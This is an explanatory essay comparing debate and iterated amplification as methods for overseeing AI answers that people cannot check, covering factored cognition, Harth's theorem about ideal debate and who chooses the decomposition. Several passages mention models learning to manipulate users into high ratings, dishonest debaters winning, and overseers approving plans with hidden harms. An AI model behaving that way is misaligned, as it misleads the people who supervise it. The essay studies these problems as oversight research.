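# Does debate need weaker decomposability assumptions than iterated amplification?

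## How amplification and debate supervise answers a person cannot check

Iterated amplification and debate train AI systems on questions too hard for any person to answer or check directly. Researchers at OpenAI published both methods in 2018. Each breaks a hard question into easier ones until a person can handle the pieces. They differ in who breaks up the question and in how many of the pieces someone has to get right.

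### The missing training signal

A machine learning system improves by using a training signal, which is any measure of how well it is doing. Sometimes a program can supply the signal, for instance by counting the score at the end of a game of Go. Often a person has to supply it, either by demonstrating the task (labelling photographs, say) or by judging the system's attempts. Judging works for more tasks than demonstrating, since someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated robot has done one.

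Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system and securing a large computer network. A single person can neither perform these tasks nor take in enough of the situation to judge a machine's performance. Waiting for results is too slow, because it may take ten years to find out whether a transit system was a good idea. Developers therefore tend to use a quick measure that usually goes along with the real goal, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model trained hard on that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

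### Iterated amplification

The proposal of Christiano and colleagues was to let the person use the model as an assistant while supervising it. Someone who cannot evaluate a transit plan alone might manage it with several copies of the model on hand, one to estimate construction costs, another to forecast how many people will ride, another to look for risks. If the person and the copies together do better than one copy by itself, the model has something to learn from. One round of training goes as follows:

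1. The person receives a question.
2. The person writes a subquestion that would help, and the current model answers it. This happens a fixed number of times, and later subquestions can depend on earlier answers.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the original question and the combined answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

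The next round starts with the improved model as the assistant. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets right only the questions that are easy enough to do alone. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then rely on it for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers, and used it to generate the training data in the person's place.

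For this to work, according to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person must be able to identify the smaller parts that make up a piece of the task, and must be able to do the smallest parts unaided. For example, defending a set of servers and routers divides into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two kinds of attack might interact. After enough further divisions, the work comes down to tasks like deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

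If every round of training succeeded perfectly, each new model would answer exactly as the person with assistants would have answered. The first model would behave like the person, the second like the person consulting copies of that same person, and the third like a person whose copies can consult further copies. Christiano calls the idealized limit of this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could build HCH, and *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* uses chess to illustrate the gap between it and a trained model. An HCH tree could play perfect chess, because each copy could hand every possible next move to a further copy until the whole game had been explored. A model that has to answer quickly cannot do this, however well it is trained.

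### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrived at their method while trying to understand amplification better. They started by observing that a person may miss a flaw in an answer but recognise it once someone points it out. The criticism may also have a flaw that someone else has to point out, and so on. A debate between two models is a way to follow this chain of criticisms until it reaches something the person can judge.

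The game starts with both models seeing a question and each stating an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict determines the reward, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of a single model, so the model trains by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

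Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, he wins. Neither debater lists every advantage of the two places. The aim is to follow a single disagreement until the judge can settle it, so a debater who drops a line of argument halfway and suggests Hawaii instead has in effect conceded and should lose.

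Debate relies on the claim that lying in the game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, a debater who says something false can expect the opponent to expose it, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training would then push the model towards honest answers, and in use it could state its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings. They also noted that it depends on the debaters being roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger Alice might lie in ways that Bob cannot refute.

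### The tree that both methods share

A decomposition is a set of subquestions whose correct answers together settle the original question. Splitting the subquestions again, and continuing until someone can answer or check each remaining question directly, produces a decomposition tree. The questions at the bottom are its leaves. A family that wonders about a trip to Bali might draw up this one:

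- Can we go to Bali in four weeks?
  - Will our passports arrive in time?
    - How soon can we apply?
    - How long does the expedited service take?
  - Can we afford it?
    - What do the flights and the hotel cost?
    - How much have we saved?

In amplification, a person sees one question at a time, along with its subquestions and their answers. The person answering the top question reads that the passports will arrive and that the money will be enough, but does not see the hotel prices behind the second answer. Another person, or a model that imitates one, answered the question about money in the same way. If the hotel price is wrong, the error can pass into the answer about money and from there into the answer about the trip.

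A judge in a debate sees one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Alice says the family can go, and Bob says the passports will be late. Alice answers that the family can apply within a week and that the expedited service takes two more weeks. Bob disputes the two weeks, and the judge looks up the processing time. The debate never reaches the budget, but the judge can still draw a conclusion about the whole trip by reasoning that Bob was free to attack the budget and would have done so if it had been the weak point.

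Following one path through a tree of questions can take far less work than answering every question in it. If each question splits into two, twenty levels of splitting give about a million leaves, but a path from top to bottom is only twenty steps long.

Both methods need suitable trees to exist. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard questions can be broken into small pieces of work. The strong version requires that a person can find the right decomposition, while the weak version requires only that a checkable one exists, whoever finds it.

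### How far the two methods reach in theory

Irving and colleagues estimated the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They could then borrow the vocabulary of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Four of its classes matter for amplification and debate, and all of them consist of yes-or-no questions:

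- P contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer by itself.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check.
- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is the variant of NP in which the checking program may toss coins and has a small chance of error.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

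The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possibilities. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

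A model that only learns to reproduce the judge's answers can solve problems in P, and one that searches for answers the judge will accept can solve problems in NP. Adding an opponent, as debate does, extends this to PSPACE. Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be written as "there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂...", ending in a condition that a polynomial-time program can check. Alice makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the "for every" moves. Alice has a winning strategy if the statement is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

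For example, suppose Alice claims in such a debate that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15, and after two more splits Alice is committed to claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether one number is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the same debate takes n splits.

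Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their construction, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit, a network of elementary logical operations on two bits each, the judge reads Bob's pointer and then three bits of Alice's record, one for the disputed output and two for its inputs. For a circuit of about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits in total. They proved more generally that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

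Amplification reaches the same class through recursion. PSPACE is also the set of questions that a program can answer by recursion to polynomial depth, calling itself on subquestions that lead to calls on further subquestions. Amplification has this structure, with the person's work as the repeated step. To count the primes in a range, for example, the person asks for the number in each half and adds the two answers. Irving and colleagues concluded that amplification and debate should have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

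Both results assume models with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false figure, so he must in effect be able to count the primes himself, and the number of steps in the best method that Irving and colleagues cited grows exponentially with n. In amplification, the finished model has to produce in one go the answer that a tree of exponentially many questions would have reached. Irving and colleagues called the complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, but the arguments led them to hope that the judge's limits need not limit the models.

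The two methods are equal on this measure, so any advantage of debate must come from what it assumes about decomposition. Amplification needs a person to find the subquestions and a model to answer all of them correctly, while debate leaves the search to the debaters and has the judge check one path. Is that a weaker assumption, and is it still weaker when the debaters have limited computing power and an argument can contain a flaw that neither of them can find?

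## What it means for a question to be decomposable

Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* defends debate without using the factored cognition hypothesis. In a reply, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained what the usual argument for debate requires and distinguished strong from weak factored cognition. The exchange that followed brought out several different meanings of "decomposable."

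### Strong and weak factored cognition

Shah defined the two versions roughly as follows:

- Strong version: for any question, a person can either answer it correctly straight away or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
- Weak version: for any question with a correct answer, there exists a decomposition tree that supports the answer. A person can verify the answer at every leaf. At every question higher up, a person can verify the answer on the assumption that the subanswers are correct, and never verifies a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

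The versions differ in who must find the tree. For instance, 8,051 is not prime, because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone who is given the two factors can check them with one multiplication. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, and for larger numbers the work of this search grows much faster than the work of checking. The weak version requires only that a person can do the multiplication, while the strong version requires that the person can also find 83.

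Shah noted that one might think the weak version implies the strong one, because a person with enough time could search through all possible decomposition trees until a good one appeared. Whether this counts as coming up with the decomposition depends on the budget, so the two versions differ only when time is limited. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and so up to 10⁴⁰ candidates for a single ten-word subquestion. HCH, as an idealization, might give each candidate to a separate copy of the person, but no training process could imitate the result.

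Shah concluded that amplification and HCH need the strong version. In amplification, a person who cannot find a good decomposition produces a bad training signal. Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters must be powerful enough to find the whole tree. An honest debater can then follow the tree. At a leaf, the debater states the answer and tells the judge to check it. Anywhere else, the debater states the subquestions and their answers, and says the answer to the main question follows from them.

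Debate therefore needs a weaker assumption than iterated amplification about human abilities but, according to Shah, a stronger one about the AI's abilities. He treated the stronger assumption as equivalent to assuming that training finds the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies in which neither debater gains by switching to another strategy.

### Existence, discovery, checking and size

Calling a question decomposable can mean that a tree of subquestions exists for it, that someone can find the tree, that a person can check each of its steps, or that the tree is finite and shallow enough to use. A tree can have some of these properties without the others.

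Mathematics has many decomposition trees that nobody has found. A provable theorem has a proof before anyone writes it down, and the proof breaks into steps that a patient reader could check. The proof exists regardless of anyone's abilities, but finding it depends on the abilities of the person or model searching for it.

Checking can fail even when every step looks simple. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about physics puzzles, including one about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but a spill does not follow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would cause a spill, but the displacement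 does not increase. No single reading makes both steps true, yet a judge who looks at one step alone can accept it on whichever reading makes that step true.

Barnes and colleagues expected this to happen often, because separating a small piece of an argument from the rest usually removes the context that made its words precise. Both methods split questions to make each piece easier, but splitting can also make the pieces harder to judge.

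A tree's size depends a good deal on how it is built. Suppose a computation takes about a million steps and two debaters disagree about the result. A tree that removes the last step, then the one before it, and so on, is about a million levels deep. A tree that asks for the machine's state at the halfway point, then splits each half the same way, is only about 20 levels deep. Barnes and colleagues used this halving to show a limit. Each claim has to describe the machine's memory at some moment, and if that description is too long for the judge to read, the debaters must fall back on vague summaries, which gives the shallow tree the same problem as the iceberg.

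Amplification and debate need these properties in different forms:

| Property | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| A tree exists | Yes | Yes |
| Someone can find it | The person, or a model that imitates the person | The debaters |
| A person can handle each step | The person combines the subanswers correctly at every question | The judge can check any step that the opponent might dispute |
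| The tree is finite and shallow | No deeper than the rounds of training can reach | No deeper than the debate is long |

Debate and amplification have similar limits on depth, since a perfect round of amplification adds only one level and the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues covers only debates of polynomial length. Their checking requirements differ less than they seem to, because a debate judge checks only one path but doesn't choose it, so every path has to end in something the judge can check. The methods differ most in discovering a decomposition, since the debaters may be far more capable than the person.

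### Harth's theorem about ideal debate

Rafael Harth formalized the weak version. He assigns each statement s in a set a positive number d(s), its difficulty for a particular person. The scale is arbitrary, so he sets the difficulty of the hardest statement that person can verify to 1.

An explanation of s is a finite list of statements s₁, ..., sₙ followed by the statement "s₁, ..., sₙ together imply s". Harth treats this inference as a separate statement with its own difficulty. Anyone who disputes s must therefore dispute either one of s₁, ..., sₙ or the claim that together they imply s.

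In his idealized debate, Alice answers the question and explains her answer. Bob points to one statement in the explanation, Alice explains that statement, and they repeat this until Alice stops. Alice wins if the judge can confidently verify the last statement Bob chose, and otherwise Bob wins.

A debate tree is a complete plan for Alice. It sets out the explanation she would give for each statement that Bob might choose, or has her stop there. Here is one for the claim that there are infinitely many primes, with the inference statements left out:

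- There are infinitely many primes.
  - For any finite list of primes, some prime is missing from the list.
    - Multiply the primes on the list and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1.
    - Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.
      - The smallest divisor of a number, not counting 1, has no smaller divisors of its own except 1.

The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of the statement at its end, because the judge has to verify nothing else. Bob wants the judge to fail, so he picks the hardest path in Alice's tree. Alice knows this and picks the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible. Harth's hypothesis for ideal debate is that for every question in some set Q, with T ranging over the debate trees for the correct answer and p over the paths in T,

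min over T of (max over p of d(p)) ≤ 1.

Suppose Alice can choose between two trees. The first has leaves with difficulties 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, and the second has leaves with difficulties 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The first tree is easier on average, but Bob would pick the leaf at 1.4 and win. Alice should choose the second tree, where the hardest leaf he can pick has difficulty 0.9.

Harth then describes the same set of questions without mentioning the debaters. Let D₀ be the statements that the judge can verify directly, which are those with d(s) ≤ 1. Let D₁ contain everything in D₀ and every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements in D₀. D₂ extends D₁ in the same way, and so on, and D is the union of all these sets. If the judge can directly verify the inferences in the example above, along with the claims about remainders and smallest divisors, then the claim that every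 number has a prime factor is in D₁, the claim about finite lists is in D₂, and the claim that there are infinitely many primes is in D₃.

His theorem is that the hypothesis holds for a set of questions exactly when D contains the correct answer to each of them. In other words, ideal debate can handle an answer if and only if someone could explain it in terms of easier statements, and those in terms of still easier ones, until only statements the judge can verify are left.

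The proof goes by induction on depth. It shows that Dₖ contains exactly the statements that Alice can defend with a tree of depth at most k:

1. For k = 0, Alice gives no explanation, so the judge has to verify her answer itself. She wins if the answer is in D₀ and loses otherwise.
2. Suppose the claim holds for k, and take a statement in Dₖ₊₁ that is not already in Dₖ. It has an explanation whose statements are all in Dₖ, so Alice can defend each of them with a tree of depth at most k. Hanging those trees under the new statement gives a tree of depth at most k + 1, and Bob still has no path that the judge cannot handle.
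3. In the other direction, suppose Alice can defend a statement with a tree of depth k + 1. Removing the top leaves a tree of depth at most k for each statement in her explanation. Those statements are therefore in Dₖ, which puts the original statement in Dₖ₊₁.

A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* pointed out that Harth had in effect derived weak factored cognition as the condition under which honesty is an equilibrium in a slightly unusual form of debate. The theorem makes the weak version precise, but it assumes that both debaters can search every possible explanation, so it ignores how hard explanations are to find. A weaker Alice might miss the best tree, and debate would then handle fewer answers than D contains. If Bob is weaker, he might miss the hardest path, which would let Alice win with explanations that a stronger Bob could defeat.

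The theorem also gives conditions only for completeness, meaning that an honest Alice defending a true answer can win. It does not settle whether a dishonest Alice could win too. Harth also assumes that every statement has one fixed meaning, so the problem with the iceberg cannot arise in his model.

### Why HCH has no matching theorem

Harth's hypothesis for HCH is that HCH can answer every question in Q, given a particular person, a time limit for each copy of that person and rules about the messages they can exchange. This defines success but gives no independent way to tell which questions qualify. Harth tried to formalize the hypothesis further and gave up, deciding that it could not be done properly.

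HCH is harder to model than ideal debate because the person does more work. In ideal debate the judge makes one decision at the end, so a single number per statement can represent everything about the judge that matters. In HCH the person reads the question, thinks of subquestions, sees the answers, thinks of better subquestions and combines the results. A model of HCH would omit most of what HCH does unless it predicted which subquestions the person would think of, and that would require a theory of how people solve problems.

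In the prime number example, someone who did well in school mathematics could handle each step of the tree above. But a person who has never seen the proof has little reason to ask whether every finite list of primes leaves one out, and even less reason to multiply the list together and add 1. They might instead ask how far apart primes tend to be, or look for a formula that generates them. Harth compares a debater to a professor who already knows the answer and is choosing the clearest way to present it, and HCH to a student who has to work it out.

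He also suggests a toy model in which a person can look through only a hundred randomly chosen explanations of a statement. If the statement has a million explanations and only one is easy, the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Alice always finds it, because ideal debaters search the whole set. Adding useless explanations can make the person's chance arbitrarily small, while the easy explanation stays as easy as before and the statement stays in D.

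Many copies working together could search the whole million. Harth does not allow HCH this kind of brute force because, he argues, a trained model could not reproduce it. He grants that HCH may find a clumsier proof, since it does not need the most elegant one, but he denies that anyone has shown that finding a proof gets harder at the same rate as following one. If HCH could consult an oracle for the best decomposition at each step, it would closely resemble ideal debate.

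### Trees that never reach the bottom

Demski worried about arguments that go on forever, and gave an example in which a debater claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the opponent disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the debater can defend it by saying that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on indefinitely. Anyone can see that these sums are wrong, but they stand in for quantities that the judge can't check directly.

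Each inference in this argument is valid, because if 2 + 3 were 6, then 2 + 2 would be 5. The argument's leaves, such as "3 is one more than 2", are all true. So a false answer has a tree that meets every condition in Shah's definition of the weak version, taken literally. Under that definition, a person can trust a conclusion because its subanswers are right, and trust those because their own subanswers are right. But in an endless tree, some chains of subanswers never reach a leaf, so this trust has no basis. Shah accepted that the definition should probably require a finite tree.

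Harth's sets automatically exclude the endless argument. The claim that 2 + 2 = 5 could enter by this route only after 2 + 3 = 6, which could enter only after 2 + 4 = 7, and so on, so none of these claims ever enters.

Real debates have a last round, but they may end before reaching a leaf. A dishonest debater might say that the supporting argument is very large and that the debate ended before reaching the part that proves their claim. Shah's argument for honesty works only if every challenge takes the debate one level down the honest debater's finite tree. Demski objected that the opponent might refuse to go down that tree and draw the debate into an endless tree instead. Shah replied that the rules could require the debaters to explore both trees, which would take about twice as much work.

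A researcher who had worked on newer debate rules also replied to Demski that, under those rules, an answer whose tree fits within the debate beats one whose tree does not. The researcher acknowledged that debaters have no incentive to be honest when they know something but no argument that a person can follow reaches the bottom of the tree before the debate ends. In practice, an argument that is too deep therefore helps the honest side no more than having no argument.

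A circular argument is an endless tree that repeats itself. Suppose one person wants to know what 6 × 7 is and asks a second person which number gives 6 when divided by 7. The second person tries to answer by asking a third what 6 × 7 is, and so on. If anyone in the chain guesses 44, then 44 is passed back up as the answer, even though everyone along the way reasons correctly from what they received. The same would happen with any other guess, including the correct one, 42.

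Circular decompositions are a particular danger for amplification, because each person sees a question without the questions that led to it and cannot tell that it has already been asked. Such a loop could preserve one of the model's random early answers through every round of training. In a debate, if the loop is short enough to fit in the transcript, the opponent can point out that the argument has returned to where it began.

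Both methods can avoid loops if every subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, on some measure that cannot shrink forever. Counting the primes in half of a range is a smaller task than counting them in the whole range, so splitting the range this way cannot cause a loop. Size is much harder to define for questions about economic policy. "Will this tax reduce employment?" may lead to "How will employers respond?", which may lead back to the effects of the tax.

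### What counts as a correct answer

Under the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree. Demski tested this with the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose he ate fish and no evidence of it survives. Then "fish" is the true answer, but no argument of any length could establish it. Demski said the weak version is clearly false if "correct" means "true".

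Shah meant "correct" in a different sense, for which he offered two definitions. A correct answer might be the one we would want an AI to give if we knew everything it knows, or it might be an accurate report of what people would justifiably believe after long reflection. Under either definition, the right reply to the question about Plato's lunch is that nobody can tell from the available information, or perhaps a guess based on what Greeks of the period usually ate. Debate could support such a reply. An opponent who claimed that Plato ate fish would have to produce evidence, and if the debaters play optimally, the judge could take a failure to produce any as a sign that none exists.

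The word "correct" could also be defined in a way that makes the weak version trivial. Later in the exchange, Shah recognised that he had been using "honest answer" to mean one that a debater can defend with arguments that eventually have no successful rebuttal. If "correct" means the same thing, it is hardly surprising that correct answers come with supporting arguments. Demski thought it would be equally uninteresting to define the correct answer as whatever HCH would say. Either definition would make the hypothesis true without providing any evidence that debate or amplification gives answers worth having.

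Shah's two alternatives both avoid the extremes, but they differ when an AI knows something it cannot justify to people. Shah gave the experience of the colour red as an example and set such questions aside. More ordinary cases are harder to set aside. A doctor who has looked at tens of thousands of X-rays may be able to tell that a shadow is dangerous without being able to explain how, and a model trained on millions of X-rays may be even better at this. It is unclear which subquestions would lead a layperson to the same conclusion.

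A layperson could check how often the model has been right about similar X-rays by looking at the patients' records. But this supports the claim that the model is usually right, and the original question was whether this particular patient is ill. If the model also explained why this shadow suggests illness, the judge might be unable to assess the explanation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the general danger that overseers who lack a model's knowledge will approve plans that look good but have serious consequences they cannot see.

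Harth thought that skills of this kind were a bigger problem for HCH than for debate. A copy of the person that exists for an hour cannot acquire a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn, and passing the question to another such copy does not help. A judge has the same limitation, but Harth argued that following an argument takes only a limited set of skills, since formal logic reduces every proof to a few kinds of steps. This is a good reason for optimism about mathematics, but a weaker reason for optimism about the X-ray, where the expert has no argument for the judge to follow.

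Barnes and colleagues ran into a milder version of the problem with a question about slinkies. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The experimenters stopped using questions like this because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could offer only observations. But a judge who could watch the video could have verified the answer directly, and the question would have been a leaf. Whether a question is decomposable therefore depends partly on what the judge can consult.

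Their rules also have the judge decide, at the end of a debate, whether a claim with an objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone, rather than whether an answer is correct in any absolute sense. This weaker standard allows for questions where the best available answer is an informed guess. Meeting it still requires a tree of arguments showing why the objection is an improvement.

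Even with a sensible meaning of "correct", the version of weak factored cognition that a real debate could use is narrower than Shah's original definition. It would require every question to have a checkable tree no deeper than some fixed number of levels, which Shah thought was presumably false. Harth's formulation is easier to defend because it always refers to a particular judge and a particular set of questions. It might hold for questions about arithmetic and fail for the same judge on questions about X-rays.

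## Who chooses the decomposition in each scheme

Even when a question has a tree of subquestions that a person could check, someone still has to come up with the subquestions. The case that debate assumes less than amplification rests mostly on having the debaters do this work instead of a person.

### Three modules and three players

Irving and colleagues compared the two methods by dividing amplification into three modules:

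- The Answerer takes a question and gives an answer.
- The Questioner takes a question and gives subquestions.
- The Checker takes a question, its subquestions and their answers, and gives an answer to the original question.

Christiano and colleagues used one model both to ask the subquestions and to combine the answers. They expected this model to need far fewer human examples than one that had to learn the whole task. Irving and colleagues split the model into a Questioner and a Checker so that they could consider changing how the Questioner learns without changing the Checker.

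Debate has three participants as well, and most of the matching is easy. The Answerer resembles a debater who proposes an answer, and the Checker resembles the judge. The Questioner and the opposing debater both probe an answer for weak points, but they learn to do it differently:

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an answer | The Answerer, which imitates the combined answers | A debater, which learns by trying to win |
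| Choose what to examine | The Questioner, which imitates a person's subquestions | The other debater, which also learns by trying to win |
| Decide the outcome | The Checker, which imitates a person | A person, or a model that imitates one |

A Questioner learns to write subquestions like the ones people wrote in its training data, so if nobody there asked about passports, it is unlikely to ask about them either. A debater learns from the judge's verdicts instead. If bringing up passports wins debates, it learns to do so more often, even if the judge would never have thought of them.

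Christiano and colleagues thought the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate was who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one. In debate, a debater answers them while defending a particular answer to the main question. A copy that looks up the price of flights to Bali has no reason to make them sound cheap, but a debater who has already proposed Bali does.

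### A thousand destinations

Irving and colleagues thought debate seemed to have an advantage when it is "superhumanly difficult to generate subquestions that are strong enough consistency checks". They thought this could happen when there are too many possibly relevant subquestions for a person to pick out the ones that matter, and gave choosing a holiday as an example.

Suppose there are 1,000 destinations, and the judge can reliably say which of any two is better. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge compares them. If Alice names anything except the best destination, Bob can name the best one and win, so she has to name it herself. Finding the best destination this way takes two statements and one comparison, and would take no more if there were a million destinations.

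In amplification, a person who can compare two places at a time might choose among 1,000 destinations by asking for the best one in each half of the list and then comparing the two answers. Halving the list until each part holds one place takes ten levels, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the full tree contains 999 comparisons. If training is perfect, each round adds one level, so the model needs about ten rounds. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

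The gap narrows if the person can handle more parts at once. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving estimated that a person splits a question into two to ten parts, whereas a debater can respond with any statement. Someone who could compare ten destinations at a time would need three levels for 1,000 destinations and six for a million.

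The example shows that debate can be shallower, but not that it can use decompositions people can't find, since anyone can cut a list in half. The stronger claim is about questions that come without a list, such as "What could go wrong with this transit plan?" Nobody can divide the possible objections in half before knowing what they are.

Whether two statements are enough also depends on the kind of question. A debater can refute Alice's choice by naming one better destination, but can't refute a claim about the average height of everyone on Earth by citing one person's height. Irving and colleagues noted that debates about averages have to keep dividing the population into smaller groups, just as the debate about primes divides a range of numbers. With about eight billion people, that takes 33 rounds of halving, and amplification would need about as many.

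Irving handles questions about averages by adding randomness. When a debater claims an average height, the judge picks a person at random and penalises the debater by the squared difference between that person's height and the claimed average. The true average gives the smallest expected penalty, so the debater does best to state it immediately.

Finally, the judge's preferences must be consistent. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Crete and Crete to Bali, then whichever one Alice proposes, Bob can win by naming one the judge prefers. Amplification would still produce an answer, but it would depend on how the person divided the list.

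### Testing the argument

The argument that debate asks less of the person has four premises:

1. Some wrong answers have a flaw that a person would recognise but would not think to ask about.
2. Amplification asks only what a person would ask, so it misses these flaws.
3. Debate rewards a debater for exposing a flaw, whether or not a person would have asked about it.
4. The debaters are capable enough to find the flaw.

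If all four are true, debate can correct some answers that amplification gets wrong.

As an example of a flaw that people overlook, Irving cited an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names received significantly more calls than those with Black-sounding names. In amplification, a person might ask about an applicant's education and experience, receive accurate answers, and still reach the wrong conclusion because the name affected the decision and the person never asked, "Am I deciding this because of the name?" This is why Irving said that a human decomposition has to be complete. In a debate, the opponent could raise the issue.

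The experiment shows that employers failed to correct for the name on their own, but not that a reminder would have changed their decisions, which the premise also requires. Mathematics gives cleaner cases. For example, someone who would never have found the factors of 8,051 can still confirm that they are 83 and 97.

The claim that amplification asks only what a person would ask is easier to dispute. Christiano and colleagues suggested that people might let the model identify useful subquestions once it was sophisticated enough. When Irving and colleagues discussed debate with readers online, a co-author said that it "doesn't really matter" whether the judge or the debaters drive the process, because the judge can always ask "What subquestion should I ask next?" Irving said that Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, of the research organisation Ought, favoured this kind of reasoning. They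 would start on the holiday question by asking for a good way to decide where to go.

Irving found this approach messy. He expected people to need a fair amount of training before their decompositions were reliably complete, and he was not very confident that training would achieve this. A debate can start with a proposed answer, such as Bali or Alaska, and go straight to the objections, which he thought would be easier for the people involved.

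Asking the model for a subquestion helps only if it has learned to suggest good ones. In ordinary amplification, it learns this from a person with assistants, who might break the request down by asking "What mistakes do people make when they hire?" The answer could easily include bias based on an applicant's name. So the résumé example doesn't show that amplification must fail, since one general question like this might be enough to fix the decomposition.

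Harder problems may not be so easy to decompose. Harth argued that people usually discover the right question by trying to answer earlier ones. He sketched a model in which each answered subquestion increases a person's understanding by a fraction c, so t subquestions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 0.1, someone with time for twenty subquestions multiplies their understanding by about 6.7. Someone who works alone for decades might have a c of only 0.0001 but answer a million subquestions, multiplying their understanding by more than 10⁴³.

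A result that large is a good reason not to take the formula literally. Harth supported the general idea with everyday examples and his own experience of getting stuck, not measurements. But the idea explains why "What should I ask next?" might be as hard as the original problem. A useful reply depends on everything the person has learned so far, and they have to put all of that into the question.

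Debate's rules can reward a debater for finding a flaw, but they must also settle who chooses what the judge examines. Beth Barnes, who ran the debate experiments at OpenAI, described the difficulty in an interview with Filan (2021). If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can only guess which claim to examine. The debaters know which mistake is real, so Barnes's rules let a debater choose the claim in return for a small deduction from their score. An honest debater can take several deductions, reach the mistake and win back more points than they lost, while a dishonest debater who keeps choosing only loses points because there is no mistake to reach. Without the deduction, a losing debater could steer every debate towards some silly question that would end in a draw.

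The co-author who thought it didn't matter who drives the process saw a different advantage in debate, as a way to choose which subquestions to train on. If a tree has a million leaves and training visits 10,000 of them at random, there is about a 1% chance of reaching a particular leaf that contains an error. A debater who knows where the error is can reach it in twenty choices. Debate would have this advantage even if the person were good enough at decomposition to write every subquestion in the tree, because nobody has time to visit them all.

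Both of these arguments assume that a debater knows where the mistake is, and neither the scoring rule nor the choice of path can guarantee that. Irving's example is the claim that there are no black swans. If exactly one exists, Bob can refute the claim by pointing to it, but if he can't find it, Alice wins with a false statement. Irving acknowledged that the case for short debates "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong". The argument therefore relies less on the person's ability only because it relies more on the models' ability.

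### Training the Questioner to find flaws

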